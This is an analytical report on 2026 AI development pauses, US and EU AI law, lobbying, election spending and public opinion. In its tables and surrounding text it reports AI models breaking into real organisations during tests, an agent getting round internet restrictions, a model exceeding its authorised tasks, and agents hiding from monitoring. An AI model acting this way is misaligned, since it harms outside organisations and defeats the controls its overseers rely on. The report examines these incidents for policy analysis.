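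Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, from February to June 2026. After its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, it also suspended external hacking tests and some riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. It disclosed the suspensions on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

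The last delay of the year concerned pre-training, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

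Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pre-training or will see the new one. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic might also notice if pre-training started early, and they could say so publicly.

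Anthropic was holding back some newer models from general release until it could detect misuse better. Customers hardly noticed the delay, because the company still released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

### The stops compared

| Stop | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | Hacking ability | Anthropic | General release | Anthropic's other models |
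| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Government's security concerns | US Commerce Department | All access | Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI's training, summer | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for coming models; the largest run | Smaller runs; customers' products |
| Astra, August | Possible critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Release and parts of development | Work that met new security rules |
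| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic | External hacking tests; riskier training | Less risky training |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Agent got round internet restrictions | OpenAI | Training, testing and use with tools | Work on less capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, October | Exceeded its authorised tasks in tests | OpenAI | Release | GPT-6 Astra |
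| Muse model, by September | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Release | Meta's earlier models |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Alignment and security below a new standard | Anthropic | Pre-training | Releases of finished models |

The terms on which each stop ended, and what it cost, are less well known:

| Stop | Length | Condition for restart | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | About four months | Unclear | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei |
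| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Government's consent | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| OpenAI's training | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Tighter security and more evidence of alignment | "Great cost", according to OpenAI |
| Astra | About four weeks | Safeguards that OpenAI's framework required | Later sales, amount unknown |
| Anthropic's tests and training | Several weeks | Unclear | Unknown |
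| OpenAI's most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Confirmed repair and new attacks on its own defences | One abandoned training run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unclear | Lost or later sales |
| Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | A "very substantial" delay, according to Amodei |

### Who gave the orders

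The US government ordered only one of these stops. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so access stopped for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

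The government stopped a model that was already on sale, although Collingridge thought that a technology becomes hard to stop once people depend on it. Few customers can have depended on the two models, because Anthropic had published their safety documentation only three days before the order. Stopping a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would be a harder test. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration, so politics may have played a part as well as safety.

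The government also influenced releases without stopping them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. That may be true, but two months earlier OpenAI had seen the government cut off a rival's best models overnight. A company that expects such an order has a reason to delay a model before it comes.

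No board, trust or court is known to have ordered any of the other eight stops. The managers who ordered them could also cancel them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism fits OpenAI's September pause, which had a clear condition for restarting, but only OpenAI judged whether it had met that condition.

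Two of the nine stops, OpenAI's summer training pause and Anthropic's suspension of tests, followed break-ins at other organisations. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its controls that is not known to have hurt anyone. The other six came before any known harm from the models concerned. This is more caution than the economic models of a race would predict. Still, four of the six (those affecting Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, the Muse model and Anthropic's next model) became known after the Hugging Face break-in, when managers had new reasons to fear a worse incident.

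The list also leaves out the cases that would tell us most about control, those in which staff asked for a delay and managers refused. Companies announce when they stop, but they rarely announce these refusals. The nine stops might be nearly all the occasions that called for one, or only a few of them.

### What the stops cost, and whether rivals gained

Most statements about the cost come from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that its new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The only outside figure comes from experts who told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power to investigate the break-in. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's operating loss for that quarter, though it leaves out the delayed training and the engineers' time. OpenAI also has a continuing cost from its expanded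 monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He calls the six-week delay very substantial because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei is describing his own company's sacrifice, but his reasoning is sound, and a delay may lose more progress now than it used to. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that AI capabilities on well-specified tasks at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). At double speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay once did.

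Mythos had the longest delay on the list, but it may not have been the most expensive. Anthropic could not meet the demand for its models in the first half of 2026, so releasing Mythos to everyone might have brought in little extra revenue at first. The delay did give rivals four months to catch up, and Amodei says it lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, even though the quarter included its training pause and nearly all of its September stop. This is unsurprising, since a training pause hurts sales only months later, when the next model arrives late. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through November, when GPT-6.1 Astra should have been on sale. The shelved release may have slowed OpenAI's growth, but competitors' new models may have done so too.

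Google had the best opportunity to benefit from its rivals' pauses. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. Nobody has shown that customers left Anthropic or OpenAI for Google because of a pause. Google would probably have released its models anyway, so their success would not prove that it gained from its rivals' restraint.

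Anthropic's customers had a more direct reason to leave in June, when the government's order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) told businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because Anthropic had added safeguards and changed the terms of access. Yet in the following quarter the company took in about half of its revenue for the first nine months of the year, so other customers more than made up for any that left.

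Investors did not punish Anthropic for its pre-training delay either. They bought about $81 billion of its shares in the November offering, according to Tech Trenches, after the prospectus disclosed the delay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei published his essay, but this is weak evidence that investors approve of caution, because they already knew about the delay. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

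On this evidence, a large developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing many customers or much of its value. There was no clear case in 2026 of a pause causing a developer's sales to fall and a rival's to rise, so it is unknown how long managers would continue a pause if that happened.

### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Many people in the industry accept that one company can wait but argue that a whole country can't, because Chinese developers would carry on and take the lead if American ones slowed down. Amodei favours slowing AI development but describes a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason.

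In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, published an analysis that challenges the objection. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. Chinese developers save time partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They also adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training material for less a few months after the first buyers. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy and slow down too.

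The estimate of 13 months comes from IFP, an American think tank, and is based on computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad, and on past trends this should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months, to six and a half. Epoch AI, a research group, compares release dates and finds a similar average lead of seven months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer.

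The same figures suggest how much a slowdown might shorten the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three of the 13 months. If American developers gave up half of their computing power, the 13 months would shrink to just under ten. If distillation still closed half of that gap, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to about five.

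A rule that made American companies hold finished models back for longer might not reduce their lead over Chinese developers at all. If the companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would have to learn from models that were six months older, which could set them back by about as much time as they seemed to gain from the delay. But the rule would do little about dangers that arise before release, because it would not slow progress inside the American companies.

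These conclusions assume that more computing power will continue to increase AI capability at the past rate, and that China depends this heavily on American work. The first assumption could fail if a developer automated its AI research while its rivals held back, because it might then advance much faster than past trends suggest. On the second, ChinaTalk admits that evidence on distillation is scarce and that estimates vary. It doubts that Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips by being more inventive, since American companies can run more experiments and also benefit from published Chinese discoveries.

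Some evidence points the other way. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 unsettled many Americans in July, after months in which the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted China would match Mythos by the end of the year. He had an interest in saying so, but even if he was wrong by a few months, the lead would be no longer than ChinaTalk's estimate.

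Chinese models are also popular. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that Chinese models released early in 2026 were within a few percent of the best American ones. By July, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* attributes this to their low price rather than greater capability. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence of which country would build the most powerful system first. It is more relevant to the cost of a slowdown, because American companies that released models late might lose customers to cheap Chinese ones. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to China.

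Analysts disagree even about programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. In April, Gradient Flow judged the American lead in coding agents to be large and not shrinking. Eight months later, ChinaTalk judged programming to be the field in which China is closest and has copied most. ChinaTalk's assessment takes into account Kimi K3 and a campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September, in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, mostly about software and long tasks.

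American companies are trying to prevent such copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data copiers obtain by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the United States could stop distillation completely and recommended cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power, on which they still rely heavily. If either measure worked, the American lead would grow, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing it. Anthropic wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and warns that the United States could lose its lead if it fails to build on it. The company has a commercial interest in these limits, since they would also hold back its competitors.

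The delays of 2026 were small compared with any of these estimates. If every American developer had postponed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic did, and Chinese developers had not been slowed by having less to copy, a lead of six and a half months would have shrunk by about a fifth. But only Anthropic is known to have postponed pre-training, so its delay did not reduce the American lead if another American company was ahead or close behind. The objection is stronger against a slowdown of a year or more, especially if China obtained many more chips in the meantime.

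## Laws, lobbying and the power of governments

When the US Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. No AI safety law gave it the power to do this. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI, but only the EU's lets an official take a model off the market because it appears dangerous.

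### Which officials can stop a model

| Rule | Can an official stop training? | Can an official stop a release? | Source of evidence | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Yes, within the EU | The European Commission's own tests; developers' documents | No known case |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Published safety frameworks; model and incident reports | No such power |
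| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Much the same as in California | No such power; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | No | Companies' own controls; outside auditors | No such power; voluntary |
| US export controls | Not directly | Yes, for foreign users | The government's own security assessment | Yes, in June |

The European Commission can test the most capable general-purpose models itself. If it finds a serious danger, it can require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if it earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. Its power also applies mainly to models on sale in Europe, so it could not order the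 withdrawal of a dangerous model that an American developer used only in the United States to build the next one.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer that breaks its published promises can therefore now be breaking the law, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of this over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, and in the third quarter Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes.

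A developer can also promise the state less than it promises the public. Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, takes this as a sign that developers will give regulators one document and work from another. He expects the same problem with any law that relies on developers' own risk reports.

Two other California bills concern the people who check developers' work. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither version would have let an official stop a model.

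### What changed between proposal and law

California came close to regulating the release of AI models in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and allowed the attorney general to ask a court to stop a dangerous activity.

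OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules of this kind should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes instead, and legislators made several. They dropped a planned regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

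Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on how risky a particular use was. These were real weaknesses, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only frontier developers, so these objections were probably not his whole reason for the veto. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, does not ban dangerous releases, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it.

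New York dropped a similar ban after its legislature had passed it. Assembly member Alex Bores's original RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. The version she agreed to in December 2025 follows California's law closely, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in one respect, requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

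In Europe, companies won more time to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's main duties by two years. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 granted part of their request. It moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies' complaint was fair because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. They had also wanted a delay to the rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI, but did not get one.

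The industry's most ambitious request was for federal rules that would override state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax bill. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had asked the federal government to override state laws in some form, though not necessarily through this ban. State attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. So did Dario Amodei, who warned that it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

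Lobbying came before each of these changes, but that does not prove it caused them. Hochul and Newsom may have had their own doubts about banning releases under a standard as vague as "unreasonable risk". Still, both states dropped the developers' legal duty not to release a dangerous model and kept their duty to publish documents.

### Money in the November elections

The companies' disagreement over state laws carried over into the elections of November 2026. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races, took opposite sides:

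| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight, with states free to act |
| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First's total is the group's own figure. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a lower count by CNBC, based on federal filings up to 20 October. In that count, Leading the Future spent about $34 million and the groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $39 million. Those groups spent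 more by either count.

Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Its share later grew to half of the $80 million the network raised (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). OpenAI is not a named donor to the opposing groups, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive one of them (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Meta, which opposes state AI rules, planned to spend $65 million on state contests (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

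Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of what its money achieved, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York City, one of its committees spent about $8 million against Bores and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost 39% to 35%. In South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, the industry's groups spent over $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost. A Montana candidate told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" after a super PAC spent $877,000 on his opponent, but he lost by 30 points, a margin that probably had other causes too.

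Winning candidates also do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulation.

The threat of such spending could matter more than the results. A legislator who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that effect would not appear in election results. But the attack on Bores also set back the attackers, as Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. About three-quarters of the money in CNBC's count went to primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays The Intercept's explanation that the networks held back once they saw how voters felt about AI. Leading the Future says instead that money does more in primaries because candidates are less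 well known, according to *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News).

Blocking a federal law takes fewer allies than passing one. A bill needs the House, the president's signature and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. This helps opponents of strict federal rules, but it only partly serves Leading the Future, because the network also needs 60 votes for a federal law that would override the states. While Congress does nothing, the state laws stand. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, will both be in the next House, with Public First's support.

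### When the government wanted fewer limits

A government can also use its power to remove a developer's safeguards. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, but did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

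Hegseth relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the narrower law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judge also called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

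That victory did not end the ban. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge warned that the government could now apply the designation to any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

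Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, a single government win is enough to put contractors at risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

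The department has a serious argument that citizens elect the government, not Anthropic, and never voted to let a supplier decide what an army may do with its equipment. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote much of surveillance law when watching millions of people would have taken far more staff than any agency had.

Refusing did not ruin Anthropic, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts would have had much more reason to comply. Three months after punishing Anthropic for its restrictions, the same administration cut off two of the company's models because it considered them too dangerous in foreign hands. Strong government power over AI can therefore lead to more caution or less, depending on what the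 officials who hold it want.

### What the companies asked for

Amodei has asked for stronger laws each year. In his 2025 article opposing the ban on state laws, he wanted developers to disclose how they test their models. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted binding audits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that developers had to slow down so safety work could keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, joint regulation of the pace by democratic governments and the industry, and safety talks with China that would leave export controls in place.

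His second essay, on 30 November, turned this into the outline of a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts, which would apply only to frontier developers:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
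- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The agency would set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or use a model beyond one until their safeguards had improved to match.

This would give officials the powers that the American laws lack, early enough to cover internal use. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and developers to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obeyed the law. But he does not say where the thresholds should be. Someone would also have to decide when a model counts as "much more capable", and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that theirs did not.

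Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They argue that even a perfectly well-behaved AI could escape human control if it became too clever for people to understand. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. To cross the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

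OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the right continuation a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower figure. A limit based on a single number would be clearer than one based on "dangerous capabilities", and the experiments on shared disasters suggest that clear limits help people cooperate. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without passing the limit. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

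The two proposals differ most in who would enforce them. Amodei would rely on law, and Altman and Brockman on standards shared by the developers. Altman and Brockman's November post names nobody to check compliance and no penalty for cheating. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further, calling for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use. The company still favoured government rules in September 2026, when it asked for mandatory national ones, but the limits in the November post would depend on rivals keeping their word.

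Altman and Brockman give a good reason for wanting a common standard. They write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other developers were following comparable rules. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports their reasoning.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He objects in an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while small ones can't. Anthropic takes in $20 million in under three hours, but an audit costing that much each year would force a start-up with $10 million in revenue to close.

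Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. That protects the start-up, but Newsom's objection to SB 1047 then applies, because a small model that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous. Any threshold will burden some harmless companies or miss some dangerous models. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against expensive audits that apply to everyone and much weaker against a waiting period for the few developers with the most capable models. Anthropic would have to wait too, but it could still gain if the law slowed a faster rival more or reassured customers about its products, so its support does not prove the plan is good for the public.

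Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would avoid the argument over how long developers should wait, but officials would still need a test for whether a system is too powerful.

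### What rivals may agree on

Developers could try to slow down together without a new law, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In September some in the industry suggested an exemption or other legal protection for safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Hanley and Rao call the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

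Much useful cooperation is already possible. If OpenAI discovers how its agents can hide from monitoring, it can tell Anthropic and Google how to close the gap. Antitrust officials said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning applies to model weaknesses, incident reports and defence methods. Developers can also test models jointly. It helps if they keep prices, customers and business plans out of the discussion.

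An agreement on speed is riskier. If three developers agreed that none of them would release a new model before March, customers would have less choice in the meantime, and a court might find that the developers had illegally agreed to limit output. A safety motive would not automatically excuse them. Each developer may decide alone to delay its own model, but promising its rivals to do so might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

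Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The department was also considering new guidance, but guidance covers only what the department will do, so state governments and private companies could still sue.

A statute would remove most of this antitrust risk, because each developer would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. OpenAI's shared standards are therefore more exposed than Amodei's waiting period, though the waiting period needs an act of Congress. This matters if Gan is right about the value of a common rule on speed, because developers cannot safely agree on one by themselves.

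### Why there is so little binding law

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, and nearly three years later no American official has a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model. Axios observed at the end of November that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law, but that is a short time for any legislature, and Congress spent part of it campaigning.

Industry influence is one explanation, and it fits the state laws best. Developers and investors opposed legal duties not to release dangerous models, and those duties disappeared, while the companies could tolerate what remained. Industry influence explains less in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure that much of the industry wanted. The industry is also no longer united. By late 2026 the heads of the two leading developers were asking for limits, and the political network that wanted stricter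 rules was outspending its opponent. Yet Congress is not even voting on Amodei's outline, as it would be if companies simply got the laws they asked for.

Rivalry between states explains Washington's reluctance better. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". A president who thinks this way could veto a law on pacing. Chinese state media, meanwhile, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. But fear of China does not explain why New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases, or why the administration was willing to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it thought security required it. Officials may object more to rules about when they must stop a model than to stopping one.

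Some of the delay also comes from real uncertainty about what to require. Europe's standards were late because they were hard to write. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI could put a number on the thresholds they want. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rules made too early could be badly designed and hold back progress, while waiting for the research to mature could take decades. He wanted companies to adopt rough commitments quickly and keep revising them, and policymakers to encourage this.

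The safety frameworks followed that advice, and some revisions loosened them. A legislature could use the same method but keep control of the revisions, for example by passing a simple rule that expires after two years unless legislators vote to renew it. Uncertainty is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into law, but a much weaker reason to deny officials any power to order a delay, since a delay is easy to reverse and gives everyone time to learn more. Amodei's waiting period also requires less knowledge than his thresholds. If the next Congress takes up the waiting period and leaves the thresholds for later, uncertainty was probably a large part of the problem. If it refuses both, industry pressure or rivalry with China is the likelier explanation.

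## What the public, employees and experts say they want

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want more rules on AI, slower development and AI under human control. This suggests that a lack of public demand is not why American legislators have passed so little binding AI law. But someone can want one of the three without the others, and survey respondents can ask for all of them without giving anything up.

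Pew Research Center, Gallup and AP-NORC (a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC) recruit their panels at random, which makes their results the most reliable. Many other pollsters survey volunteers and adjust the results to match the population, which works less well if the volunteers have unusual opinions.

### Rules, speed and control

In spring 2025, Gallup asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

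Later polls found majority support for more government action on AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a pollster aligned with progressives, reports that in October 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little. In both polls, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held these views. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of the 1,690 adults surveyed would let the federal government block a risky system, a power that American AI safety laws lack.

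In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). AP-NORC's September poll gave similar results, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of those three answers. If opinion changed little between the polls, people who are unsure mostly choose "about right" or "too slow" when they have to pick, so the majority for "too fast" does not depend on pushing undecided people into an answer.

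In a September CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, respondents usually preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

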